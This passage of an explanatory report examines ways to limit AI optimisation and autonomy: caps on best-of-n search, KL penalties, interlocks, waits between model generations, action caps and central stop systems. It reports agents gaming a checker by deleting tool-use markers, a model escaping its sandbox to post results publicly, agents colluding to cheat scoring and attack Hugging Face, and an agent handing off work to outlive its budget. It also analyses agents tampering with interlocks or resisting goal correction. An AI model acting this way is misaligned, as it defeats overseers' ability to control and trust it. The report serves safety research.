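Going from 10 answers to 1,000 raises the limit on the win rate by only 9 percentage points but makes the bound on harm 100 times weaker. This favours a low cap on the number of answers when an occasional bad one could do serious damage.

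### Penalties for departing from a trusted policy

Developers can also build the restraint into training. They subtract a penalty from the reward, so that the model maximises

expected score − β × KL divergence from the trusted policy,

where a larger β keeps the model closer to the policy. This is standard practice when developers train language models on human ratings.

Unlike a quantilizer, the KL penalty does not cap how much more likely a rare harmful action can become. Suppose an action has a probability of one in a billion under the trusted policy, and a new policy takes it 1% of the time but otherwise behaves as before. The action is now ten million times as likely, yet the KL divergence is only about 0.15. Choosing the better of two answers sampled from the trusted policy can produce a larger divergence, 0.19, although it at most doubles the probability of any answer. At β = 1, the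 new policy has a higher penalised score than the trusted one if the rare action scores more than about 15 points above average.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors in the score are heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high scores while barely diverging from the trusted policy and being no more useful than it. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, the penalty on divergence works, and weakening it makes the best policy more and more useful.

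A simple precaution is to limit the range of the score. If the score always lies between 0 and 1, the best penalised policy can make an action at most e^(1/β) times as likely as it is under the reference policy. This limit is about 2.7 at β = 1, but about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

### What experiments on over-optimisation have found

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two models that score answers. The scores of ordinary text looked roughly normally distributed, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed. They warn that the errors are probably not independent of true value, and that future sources of reward could have heavier tails.

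The distribution of scores is a poor warning sign, however. Gui and colleagues tested 13 scoring models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, with 32 answers to each question. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code generation, the highest-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than the average answer. One scoring model did best when choosing between 2 answers and lost 6 percentage points of accuracy by the time it had 32. Three others reduced accuracy as soon as there was any choice, by up to 17 points. The spread of the top scores did not predict which combinations would fail, but checking whether the top-scoring answers were correct did.

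They then used half the data to choose a cap on *n* and the other half to test it. In the six bad combinations, the cap raised accuracy by about 9 points over best-of-32. The average gain across all 65 was less than 1 point, because most combinations didn't need a cap.

Results on the same task can differ between scoring models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as *n* increased. Gui and colleagues found no clear fall on the same problems with four scoring models and up to 256 answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* also proposes a method that lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers. With this method, accuracy kept rising with *n*.

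*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes a variant of best-of-n that provably removes reward hacking when success is measured by win rate, or how often an answer beats other answers. This measure suits a chatbot better than an agent with real tools, because a disaster lowers the win rate no more than a narrow loss does.

### Whether weaker search prevents power-seeking

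A plan to gain power may really earn the reward that the planner predicts, so more accurate scoring would not rule it out. Weaker search only makes the agent less likely to find it. Suppose one in 10,000 plans gains power, and these plans outscore all the others. A planner that samples 100 plans and chooses the highest-scoring one will choose a plan that gains power about 1% of the time. If it samples 10,000, it will do so about 63% of the time.

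This helps only if gaining power takes an unusual plan. The investing agent with a four-step window had only 16 plans to compare, and half began with investing. People often try to earn money and gain influence, so a distribution based on human behaviour also includes many such plans. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilizers along with other decision rules.

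### Whether weaker search costs too much

Google DeepMind doesn't expect satisficers or quantilizers to be worth the loss in performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that they make an agent worse at all planning, whereas combining a shorter horizon with approval, as MONA does, leaves short-term planning intact. The paper acknowledges that researchers haven't tested most such methods on frontier systems. In the example with normal errors, going from 1,000 plans to 10 halves the true value of the result, which supports the paper's concern about worse planning. But Gui and colleagues' caps reduced performance only a little, because they applied only where the scores had failed a test.

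Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers should limit how strongly they optimise general-purpose AI. They argue that training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, and that no objective fully captures what the developers want. Whether more optimisation then helps or harms depends on the tails of the mismatch's distribution, which nobody can measure without a precise definition of the true goal. Since developers can't know in advance when more optimisation will become harmful, Maier and colleagues recommend stopping training early or restricting the model's size.

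The claim that severe failure is a plausible default is weaker than the rest of the argument, because the mathematical results behind it cover only particular families of distributions. The argument also doesn't establish how early to stop. Unless designers can locate the breaking point, they can't tell whether a given limit is safely below it.

For search at the time of use, an engineer can at least measure part of the curve on tasks where people can check the results. Gui and colleagues prove that a test with *n* answers can't rule out a decline at larger numbers, so the cap should be no higher than the largest *n* tested. The cap also has to cover the whole system. If a program runs best-of-100 and a user picks the best of 50 runs by the same score, the result is a best-of-5,000 search.

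## Stopping an agent from improving itself or building successors

A cap on search or a short horizon limits only one version of an agent. An agent that can edit its own code could remove the limit, and one that can start other programs could write a new agent without it. The engineer has to work out whether the agent has a reason to do either, and have a way to stop it if it does.

### When an agent has reason to change itself

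Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, model an agent whose every action has two parts: something it does in the world, and the policy or goal it will have at the next step. The goal is a **utility function**, which gives each situation a score between 0 and 1. Whether the agent changes itself depends on how it values the future:

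| Agent | Goal it uses to score the future | Behaviour it expects from its changed self | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have by then | Old or new, with the same result | It adopts a goal that every situation satisfies |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | The same as before the change | It doesn't care whether it changes, and may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present goal | What the changed self would really do | It makes only changes that serve its present goal equally well |

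In one of their examples, an agent plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent uses the bug, and then only has to make sure that nobody changes the function back. A realistic agent does not use it, because its present goal is to win and its later self would stop trying to.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later switches to will also act optimally by the original goal. Designers therefore don't need to penalise self-modification, and the agent can still make harmless changes such as speeding up its code. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reaches a similar conclusion and adds that an agent that judges by its present goal will not choose to change how it discounts later rewards.

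By the same reasoning, a realistic agent will resist people who want to correct its goal. It may also turn off its own learning or exploration if these lower its expected score. The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, and it doesn't rule out the chess agent altering the chess program to report wins.

Most importantly, the theorem is about keeping the goal, and a realistic agent still has reason to get better at achieving it. The break-even formula applies to self-improvement as it does to any other detour. If rewriting a tool takes ten minutes and makes the agent 10% faster, the rewrite is worthwhile at horizons above 110 minutes. If it makes the agent twice as fast, the rewrite is worthwhile above 20 minutes.

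### What a rolling window changes

Everitt and colleagues assume a constant discount factor, so the agent and its later self agree on the relative value of future rewards. With a rolling window they disagree, which gives the agent a reason to interfere with its later self.

The investing agent from earlier, which invests for ever when it has a four-step window, shows how. Suppose it now foresees this and can change its own settings while it takes its first step. It counts only what it earns in steps 1 to 4:

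| Change to its later self | Best first step | Later self in steps 2 to 4 | Earnings that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Harvest | Invests three times | 1 |
| Lengthen the window to 100 steps | Harvest | Invests three times | 1 |
| Fix the end date at step 4 | Invest | Harvests three times | 4.5 |

A later self that keeps the agent's current end date will maximise exactly the rewards the agent counts now, so no other change can do better by the agent's current standard. A later self with a longer horizon would give up some of those rewards for ones that arrive after the current end date, which the agent doesn't count. The agent therefore has a reason to make its later self keep the current end date, but no reason to extend its horizon.

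This is good news about power-seeking, but it creates a problem for operators because the bound agent counts no rewards after step 4. Every action then scores the same, so the agent's behaviour is hard to predict. Operators who want to keep a rolling window in place should store the setting where the agent can't write to it.

Building a successor is more dangerous, because a short-sighted agent has no reason to make the successor shut down once the agent's horizon has passed. Suppose an agent counts only the reward it gets in the next ten hours, and gets 1 per hour. It could spend two hours writing a program that gets 3 per hour, for a total of 24 instead of 10. Adding a timer that switches the program off at hour ten would take six more minutes and lose 0.3 of reward for no gain, so the agent leaves it out. The program then keeps running after the task it was meant for. It may also plan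 much further ahead than the agent, which compared designs only by their results within ten hours. The agent would have no incentive to build this program if its horizon were three hours or less.

### Interlocks on time and power

An interlock stops the agent whatever the agent wants. The stop button is one of three that Holtman describes. His agent switches permanently to "stop" mode as soon as one of these conditions holds:

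- Someone presses the stop button.
- t > T_max, where t is the number of steps the agent has run.
- U_p > U_max, where U_p is the planner's own expected utility, meaning the discounted total reward it expects from its best policy.

The designers set T_max and U_max. Holtman leaves all three conditions out of the planning world, so the planner has no direct reason to avoid triggering them.

The time limit is meant for cases in which human overseers can no longer act. It doesn't limit how much the agent does before it expires, and a fast-improving agent could do a lot in that time.

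The limit on expected utility is meant to catch runaway growth. It covers power from any source, so the designers don't have to predict how the agent will gain it. The investing agent's best four-step plan always earns 4.5 times its present capacity. With U_max at 10, the interlock works like this:

| Step | Capacity | U_p | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.5 | Go |
| 2 | 1.5 | 6.75 | Go |
| 3 | 2.25 | 10.1 | Stop |

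Because U_p is a forecast, the interlock can also stop an agent before it acts. At γ = 0.9, an agent that gets a reward of 1 per step has a forecast total of 10. The five-step detour that doubles its reward per step raises the forecast to 11.8. If U_max is 11, the agent stops as soon as the planner finds the detour. Holtman points out that the interlock stops an agent that finds a plausible way to tamper with its sensors and register an enormous reward. A plan to coerce people can trigger it too, if the planner gives the plan a high enough chance of working.

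### Where the power interlock fails

U_p comes from the agent's own world model and planner, so the interlock depends on the accuracy of their estimates. A small error may not matter. If the planner predicts that the detour will raise earnings by 80% instead of 100%, the detour scores 10.6 and the agent starts it, but one step later the rest of the detour is worth 11.8 and the interlock stops the agent. It is more dangerous if an experiment unexpectedly makes the agent ten times as capable, because U_p rises only after the agent has that ability.

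The interlock also works only if the agent's goal leaves room for improvement. If rewards can't exceed 1 per step and γ is 0.9, U_p can't exceed 10. An agent that already earns 0.95 per step has a U_p of 9.5, so U_p can rise by at most 0.5, however much power the agent gains. Holtman recommends capping rewards to make tampering less attractive, but a lower cap makes U_p a less informative measure of power.

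Good luck can also trigger the interlock. If U_max is 10% above normal, a 20% rise in the price of the agent's product shuts the agent down. If the operators raise the threshold after every false alarm, they gradually give the agent room to gain power.

An agent could also damage the interlock by accident, because its world model is wrong or it takes a random exploratory action, or while pursuing something else. Holtman proposes surrounding the agent's hardware with sensors and penalising any intrusion. If B is the most the agent could gain by tampering and the penalty is 200 × B, even a plan with a 99% chance of going undetected has an expected penalty of 2B. He also suggests a decoy button that brings a large reward and has a lower penalty for intrusion. An agent that learns to fool the sensors should go for the button first, and pressing it triggers an interlock.

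### A successor that is already running

An agent that can't alter its own hardware can still build a more capable agent elsewhere. U_p covers both cases, because the planner includes the reward it predicts the successor will obtain. If the planner predicts that the agent and its successor together will be too powerful, the interlock stops the agent before it finishes the successor.

But suppose U_max is 150, the agent's U_p is 100, and it expects a successor to raise this to 130. It builds and starts the successor, which instead raises U_p to 300. The interlock then stops the original agent, but the successor keeps running. Holtman thinks a successor is unlikely to have interlocks of its own, because adding them would not increase the reward the planner was maximising. He describes the general problem of stopping successors as unsolved.

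In this example, the interlock also shuts down the only planner that was measuring U_p. It would be safer to put the limit on the computers than in the agent. If the agent can start programs only on machines its operators control, the operators can stop every version at once by cutting off those machines. This fails once a successor is running on someone else's server.

### How quickly generations could follow one another

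Suppose an AI company takes 12 months to produce a new generation of agents. That generation does research twice as fast, so the next takes 6 months, the one after that 3 months, and so on. The time needed for *n* generations is

12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 × (1 − ½ⁿ) months.

This total never reaches 24 months, so an unlimited number of generations fits into the first 24 months. If the company has to wait half a month after each generation before starting the next, the total becomes 24 × (1 − ½ⁿ) + n/2 months.

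| Generation | Time to develop it | Finished after, with no wait | Ready for use after, with a half-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12.5 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 18 months | 19 months |
| 5 | 3 weeks | 23.25 months | 25.75 months |
| 10 | 17 hours | 23.98 months | 28.98 months |
| 20 | 1 minute | 24.00 months | 34.00 months |

With the wait, the number of generations no longer becomes infinite by a fixed date. The wait slows development only slightly at first, and is longer than the development time only from the sixth generation on. Growth is still very fast, because the pace approaches two generations a month. Even if each generation is only 20% more capable than the last, capability grows about 80-fold in a year at that pace. With a wait of two and a half months, it grows about 2.4-fold.

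Development times are unlikely to keep halving until they reach a minute. Experiments and training runs take time however good the researchers are, which has the same effect as a wait. If improvements get harder to find as quickly as the agents get better at finding them, development times don't shrink at all. According to *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a software agent that revises its own code eventually stops making progress if its range of possible changes stays the same, and its progress can keep speeding up only if new changes keep becoming available.

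### Requiring a proof before each change

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) set out the strictest rule for self-improvement before any working system existed. It describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite gives higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, code, environment and rewards. Leaving the code alone includes the option of searching for a better rewrite later, so the program accepts a change only if it can prove that waiting for another is not worthwhile.

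Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has to ignore improvements that it can't prove useful, which would slow it down a great deal. But it judges usefulness by its own utility function, which explicitly allows for actions that extend the machine's life, so a rewrite that helps it avoid being switched off could pass. To keep a limit in place, an engineer would have to require a different proof, showing that each new version still obeys the limit.

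### Testing each change, with some parts frozen

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes to itself instead of proving that they help. Besides its gains on SWE-bench, it raised its score on Polyglot, a coding test in several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in an isolated environment with a strict time limit and restricted network access. They monitored the changes and kept a record of each agent's ancestry so they could trace a fault and return to an earlier version. The system could test a change without a person approving it first.

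Freezing the language model limited the run, but the run's improvements to the agent also helped a newer model. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks in the starting agent and 59.5% in the best evolved agent. Operators who judge a self-improving system while its model is frozen therefore need to judge it again when they upgrade the model.

A side experiment shows how a frozen test can fail. The language model sometimes wrote that it had run a tool when it hadn't, and Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this. Their checker looked for markers that the agent's code added whenever it used a tool. Markers in the model's own text meant it had faked the tool use. One agent got a perfect score after two modifications by removing the code that added the markers, although its instructions forbade this. The agent could not see or change the checker,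 but it could change the data the checker relied on. Such cheating was more common when agents could read the checker.

Newer systems keep less of the improvement process fixed. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each agent gets its instructions on what to improve from a fixed procedure written by people. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this procedure part of the code that the agent can edit. One of the tests was predicting which research papers a conference would accept. The system's median score over five runs rose from 0 to 71%, but stayed at 0 when the improvement procedure was held fixed. Part of the gain came from learning to answer in the right format, which the starting agent couldn't do.

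The improved procedures also helped with grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, an area in which they had not been developed. The generation model assumes this kind of gain, in which the system gets better at making improvements. However, the team says that its results don't yet show self-accelerating improvement. The language model and the tests stayed fixed, and in the main experiments so did the rule for choosing which agents to modify. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey covering robots and other agents with bodies, finds that most of the work it reviews involves some self-improvement but that few systems improve the improvement process itself.

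Agents are harder to test when they can edit the procedure they use to update themselves. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a change to this procedure can alter the evidence, permissions and checks that apply to later updates, so the result of an earlier privacy test may no longer be valid. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), which describes another self-improving coding agent, notes that a bad edit can persist in all of an agent's descendants. Its experiments ran in containers that had no network access and could read the host computer's files but not change them.

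### What each kind of limit leaves open

| Limit | Effect in the generation model | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5 rounds | Development ends after 23.25 months | One round can contain a very large change, and someone can restart the count |
| Half-month wait | The pace never exceeds two generations a month | Growth continues without end |
| Test before each round | Development ends at the first failed test | The test can miss a problem, or the agent can learn to pass it |
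| Frozen components | Gains level off once the frozen parts hold the system back | The parts that can still change may be enough, or someone may upgrade the frozen ones |

A cap on the number of self-improvement rounds is the easiest limit to enforce when a fixed outer program counts the rounds, as in the 80-round runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine. But the cap gives little assurance of safety unless people also limit how much can change in each round.

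Tests respond to what the agent can actually do, but a self-improving system makes many attempts to pass them. Suppose a test catches 90% of unsafe versions, independently each time. A single unsafe version has a 10% chance of passing, but if the system produces ten unsafe versions, the chance that at least one passes is 65%, and with 80 it is almost certain. Reviewers should therefore keep a second test that isn't used to choose versions, and treat repeated failures as a reason to stop.

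Choosing what to test is also difficult. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for AI companies to agree on capability limits and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. One of the measures would be pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. On its own, this measure would miss any improvement from later reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Research ability is also getting harder to measure directly, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

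### Anthropic's 14-day wait

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed legal speed limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They are meant to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait.

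Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It can still use older models.

This makes the wait weaker than the one in the generation model, where all work stops for half a month. It still rules out unlimited generations in a finite time, because in any 14-day period only models that existed at the start can do the research. But the rule also has to cover small improvements. Otherwise a company could make many small upgrades, none of which counts as advancing the frontier.

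The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated the effect in December. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median delays, assuming that companies keep up the wait throughout the period of rapid progress:

| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
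| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The forecast for the longer wait assumes that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous.

Anthropic separately delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks while its other research continued. Lifland estimates the effect of this delay at only two to three days, which is probably a slight underestimate. That estimate doesn't apply to the 14-day wait, which would recur with every new frontier model.

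*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Because both sets of estimates come from one model, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

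The mathematician Olle Häggström does a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Six more generations with a 14-day wait each add up to 84 days of delay, or less if progress continues during the waits. He considers this hopelessly inadequate and wants Anthropic to stop. Lifland is more positive about waits and would make them longer, but thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress.

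Limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable might gain more time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping this use at 15% of a company's total computing power from January 2027 would delay runaway progress by a year. In the forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo rate such caps as about as good as deployment delays or slightly better, and recommend using both.

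Another option in the post is a freeze, which bars every model above a chosen level of capability from AI research. In the generation model, if only the first generation may do the research, every later generation takes 6 months, so the company has three generations after 24 months and gains two more each year. Unlike a fixed wait, a freeze stops better models from speeding up work on the next generation, but it works only if people can tell which models are above the chosen level.

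## Limiting how long an agent acts on its own

Waits and freezes control when a new model comes into use, but not how long it then works without a person checking. Unchecked work is one of the easier things to limit in agents built on language models, because the program that carries out the model's commands can count them and stop after a set number.

### What operators can cap

In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of agent safety, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an agent's budget as limits on delay, money, energy and tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. Operators can also cap the number of actions and restrict what the agent remembers from one run to the next.

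| Cap | What can still happen |
|---|---|
| Number of actions | One command can start a script, or a second agent, that runs for hours |
| Tokens of reasoning | The agent can reuse reasoning it saved earlier, or plan without writing the plan down |
| Elapsed time | A faster model, or ten copies at once, can do more in the same hour |
| Spending | The agent can use things that cost it nothing, such as free accounts or other people's computers |
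| Memory between runs | Files and messages from earlier runs still carry information |

None of these caps shortens the optimisation horizon. Suppose an agent may take 100 actions, but its job needs 150. If the agent values only the finished job, its best plan is to work for 95 actions and use the last five to write notes for another agent. With 150 actions it would not need a successor, so the cap creates an instrumental goal of handing over its work. An agent trained to count only the rewards of its own run has no such reason to do so.

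A time cap can prevent harm that takes persistence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, its operators told it to post results only to the company's Slack, but the task instructions called for posting them on GitHub, a public site. The model followed the task instructions. Its sandbox, the closed environment it ran in, blocked the upload, so the model spent an hour finding a way out and then posted the results. Earlier models had given up when blocked. A 30-minute cap would have stopped this upload, but a faster model might need only ten minutes.

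OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Training them to remember reduced the problem, but the problem is still a reason to prefer short runs, even for an agent that does not seek power.

### Allowing one more action at a time

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes regulating agents by how many actions they take in a row without a person. An agent may take up to T actions if there is enough evidence that every sequence of T − 1 actions carries very low risk. Sequences of T actions then count as "acceptable", meaning low risk. They become "strongly acceptable", meaning very low risk, only after experience at that length. The limit can then rise to T + 1.

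A developer would submit to a regulator the list of actions the agent may take, the longest sequence of actions it may carry out before a person steps in, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. Osogami would exclude any action that is dangerous by itself. The limit could apply only to actions that affect the outside world, such as a payment or a request to another program, and not to single tokens of reasoning.

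A purchasing agent, for example, might be able to search a catalogue, write to suppliers and place orders of up to $500. If its developer has records of 10,000 runs of nine actions each without serious harm, and the regulator accepts this as evidence of very low risk, the agent may take ten actions in a row before it has to ask someone. Osogami intends the rule to slow agents down. If gathering the evidence for each further action takes a month, the limit reaches 100 actions after seven and a half years.

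If an agent completes 10,000 runs without serious harm, this establishes with 95% confidence only that its rate of serious harm is below about 3 in 10,000 runs. An agent that makes a million runs a year could still cause up to about 300 serious incidents annually. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without serious harm at each run length.

### Testing the step from T − 1 to T

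Osogami's rule assumes that one more action adds only a little risk. This is reasonable when actions are small and people can undo them, but some harms occur only past a threshold. If the purchasing agent's company has $4,800 in its account, the agent can place nine $500 orders before a tenth overdraws the account, so records of nine orders would show no sign of the danger.

The agent's behaviour can also change abruptly as the step limit rises. The resource-gathering detour described earlier breaks even at ten steps, so an agent that counts rewards only within its own run has no reason to take it at a limit of nine, but has a reason to take it in every run at a limit of eleven. The gain in power from one such run is small, so this doesn't refute Osogami, but nothing in the earlier records shows that the change is coming.

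The rule also requires every sequence of T − 1 actions to be safe, but nobody can test them all. With 20 possible actions, there are 3.2 million sequences of length five and 64 million of length six. Real records cover only the sequences that one agent tends to choose, and a better agent chooses others. OpenAI's earlier models stopped when the sandbox blocked them, so their records were little use for predicting the behaviour of the model that kept trying for an hour.

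People can deliberately steer an agent towards dangerous sequences of actions. In *LPS-BENCH*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 agents on 570 cases with simulated tools. In one type of case, a user splits a harmful goal into subtasks that each look safe. The agents kept failing, both in attacks like this and when well-meaning users gave vague instructions. Adding safety instructions helped some models more than others, but substantial failures remained.

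Limiting the number of actions an agent takes also requires deciding what counts as one action. OpenAI reports that its long-running model once used a single command to start a second coding agent inside its own session. Osogami argues that an agent isn't ready for deployment if its actions are too open-ended to judge one by one. Taken literally, this excludes any agent that can run arbitrary commands, including most coding agents.

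The same number of steps can also mean different things for different kinds of agent. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* that simulated robots could break down on tasks of only a few steps, while web agents stayed reliable at similar lengths. These are failures of ability, not safety, but they suggest that a regulator would need a separate limit for each kind of agent, as Osogami also proposes.

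### Computing power as the threshold

Existing rules mostly use **training compute**, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities above 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of training compute is

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

Training Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens took an estimated total of about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the EU's threshold. This figure is hard to hide and is available before anyone deploys the model. But it is the same whether an agent built on the model takes one action or a million. Using a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so even a run of ten million tokens would add less than a millionth to the training total.

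A threshold on **inference compute**, the computation used while the model runs, would respond to longer reasoning and search. Osogami gives four reasons why this isn't enough:

- Researchers know much less about how ability grows with inference compute than with training compute.
- Many people can run the same agent in parallel, which raises the chance that one copy finds a harmful shortcut.
- An agent can store the results of one run and use them in another, so it is unclear where a run ends.
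- An agent that keeps learning can train itself to do in one step what used to take a long search.

The middle two reasons also apply to a limit on actions, unless regulators count actions across copies and runs. Osogami would keep training compute as part of a wider set of rules. This seems right, since regulators can use training compute to identify the models whose runs most need a limit.

### A ban on long-term planning agents

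Michael Cohen, who designed BoMAI, and four co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, made a stricter proposal in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt et al., 2024). They argue that governments should prepare for AI systems that nobody can safely test. They are concerned with **long-term planning agents**, especially those that plan over long periods far better than people do. Such agents have a strong incentive to remove people's control over their rewards, and tests are unlikely to reveal this in a sufficiently capable agent. Cohen and his co-authors therefore conclude that developers should not be allowed to build agents this capable, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to do so.

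OpenAI's experience partly supports the point about testing. Its evaluations before internal use missed the long-running model's unwanted behaviour, which appeared only once staff were using the model. But OpenAI then paused access, built new tests from the failures and restored limited access with better monitoring, so testing and correction can still work at this level of ability. The argument for a ban concerns agents that could hide their intentions until correction was no longer possible.

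The legal category is difficult to apply. If tests can't reliably detect dangerous long-term planning, a regulator can't use them to decide which agents to ban. The proposal instead counts a system as dangerous if its developer used enough resources to make the dangerous abilities possible. Osogami notes that training compute is the only specific measure it suggests. A compute threshold could ban a large model that only answers questions and allow a smaller one that plans ahead using a search program added later.

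A ban would also mean giving up large benefits. OpenAI's long-running model, which its developers built to work alone for a long time, disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Whether a ban is worth losing such benefits depends on how likely capable agents are to seek power, which Thorstad and others dispute.

Regulators have so far asked for assessment and disclosure. The EU requires developers of models above its threshold to provide technical documentation, among other duties. According to the website TensorFeed, California's frontier AI law has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers that earn over $500 million a year. These developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Neither law bans long-term planning agents or limits how many actions an agent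 may take.

These laws also affect some agents that the public never uses. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with both laws, covers the company's released models and, in some cases, models it uses internally, where the risk is that they get around oversight. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that by September 2026 some members of the US Congress were also pushing for mandatory off switches.

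### How short runs add up to long ones

The purchasing agent can overdraw the account without placing ten orders in one run, by placing five today and five tomorrow. Osogami's definition concerns whether a sequence is safe from any starting point that people would normally meet without the agent, but tomorrow's run starts from the balance that today's run left. A limit of nine orders per run would not prevent the overdraft, but a limit of nine a week across all runs would if someone tops up the account each week.

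Saved notes let an agent continue a project from one run to the next. Fifty runs of 20 actions, each starting with the notes from the last, can carry out a project of nearly 1,000 actions. Deleting the agent's memory doesn't prevent this if the notes are in a shared folder or in the comments of a program the agent is writing.

Osogami extends his proposal to teams of agents by counting the actions in an **action graph**, which links each agent's actions to those of the agents that use its results. A central controller can add these up. Agents that work together without a controller would have to report their actions to each other, and he has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

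In July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents cooperated without permission. The company had given tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking ability, which each was meant to take alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 discovered a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files within five days. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they worked together on ways to cheat the scoring. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

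A limit on each agent's actions would not have caught how much the agents did as a group. The group's action graph had at least 70,000 entries, but the average was about 58 messages and files per agent, so a cap of 100 per agent would not have stopped a typical member. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, found that the agents reached milestones together that none could have reached alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which an agent that cared only about the reward for its own run would have had no reason to do.

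One agent also got past the limit on its own run. As its computing budget ran low, it handed its work to a newer agent with more resources, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The successor began organising other agents' work, and METR estimates that the successor sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it. These figures are approximate because METR had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading.

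Limits on runs still had some effect. Activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, although METR doesn't know why so many ended together. The handover shows that if runs end one by one, the remaining agents can keep the project going, so the runs need to end together. Operators should therefore give all agents started for the same purpose a shared budget as well as individual ones, and end every run when the shared budget is used up.

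### Stopping every run from one place

Operators have to set a cap in advance, but they also need to be able to stop a run when something unexpected happens. In the case Stan reports, an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training sandbox and ran for two and a half hours before the company stopped it.

In November 2026 the company described a central system for this in OpenAI's *Control Room*. It tracks all the jobs in which the company's researchers run models, including training, evaluation and data processing, and stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the steps:

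1. Monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of the model at work. Depending on the risk, they raise an alarm or pause the job themselves.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks for model output, the program that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't.

Stored copies of earlier permissions cause the delay of up to 35 seconds, which OpenAI is working to remove. The system covers all research jobs with frontier models, and OpenAI is extending it to other research. OpenAI's public services have separate arrangements.

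If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the program refuses all requests until it works again. An agent that disables Control Room therefore stops itself, and so loses the usual benefit of attacking an off switch, unless it can forge a permission. The check is also outside the agent, so it doesn't depend on the agent remembering an instruction to stop. Osogami suggests that agents could count their own actions and shut down at the limit, but a model that forgets instructions on long runs can't be relied on to do this.

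A large group of agents can still do a lot in 35 seconds. If each agent acts every two seconds, it takes about 17 more actions before it stops, and 700 agents take about 12,000 between them. Refusing further output also doesn't undo earlier commands, so a program the agent has already started on another computer may keep running.

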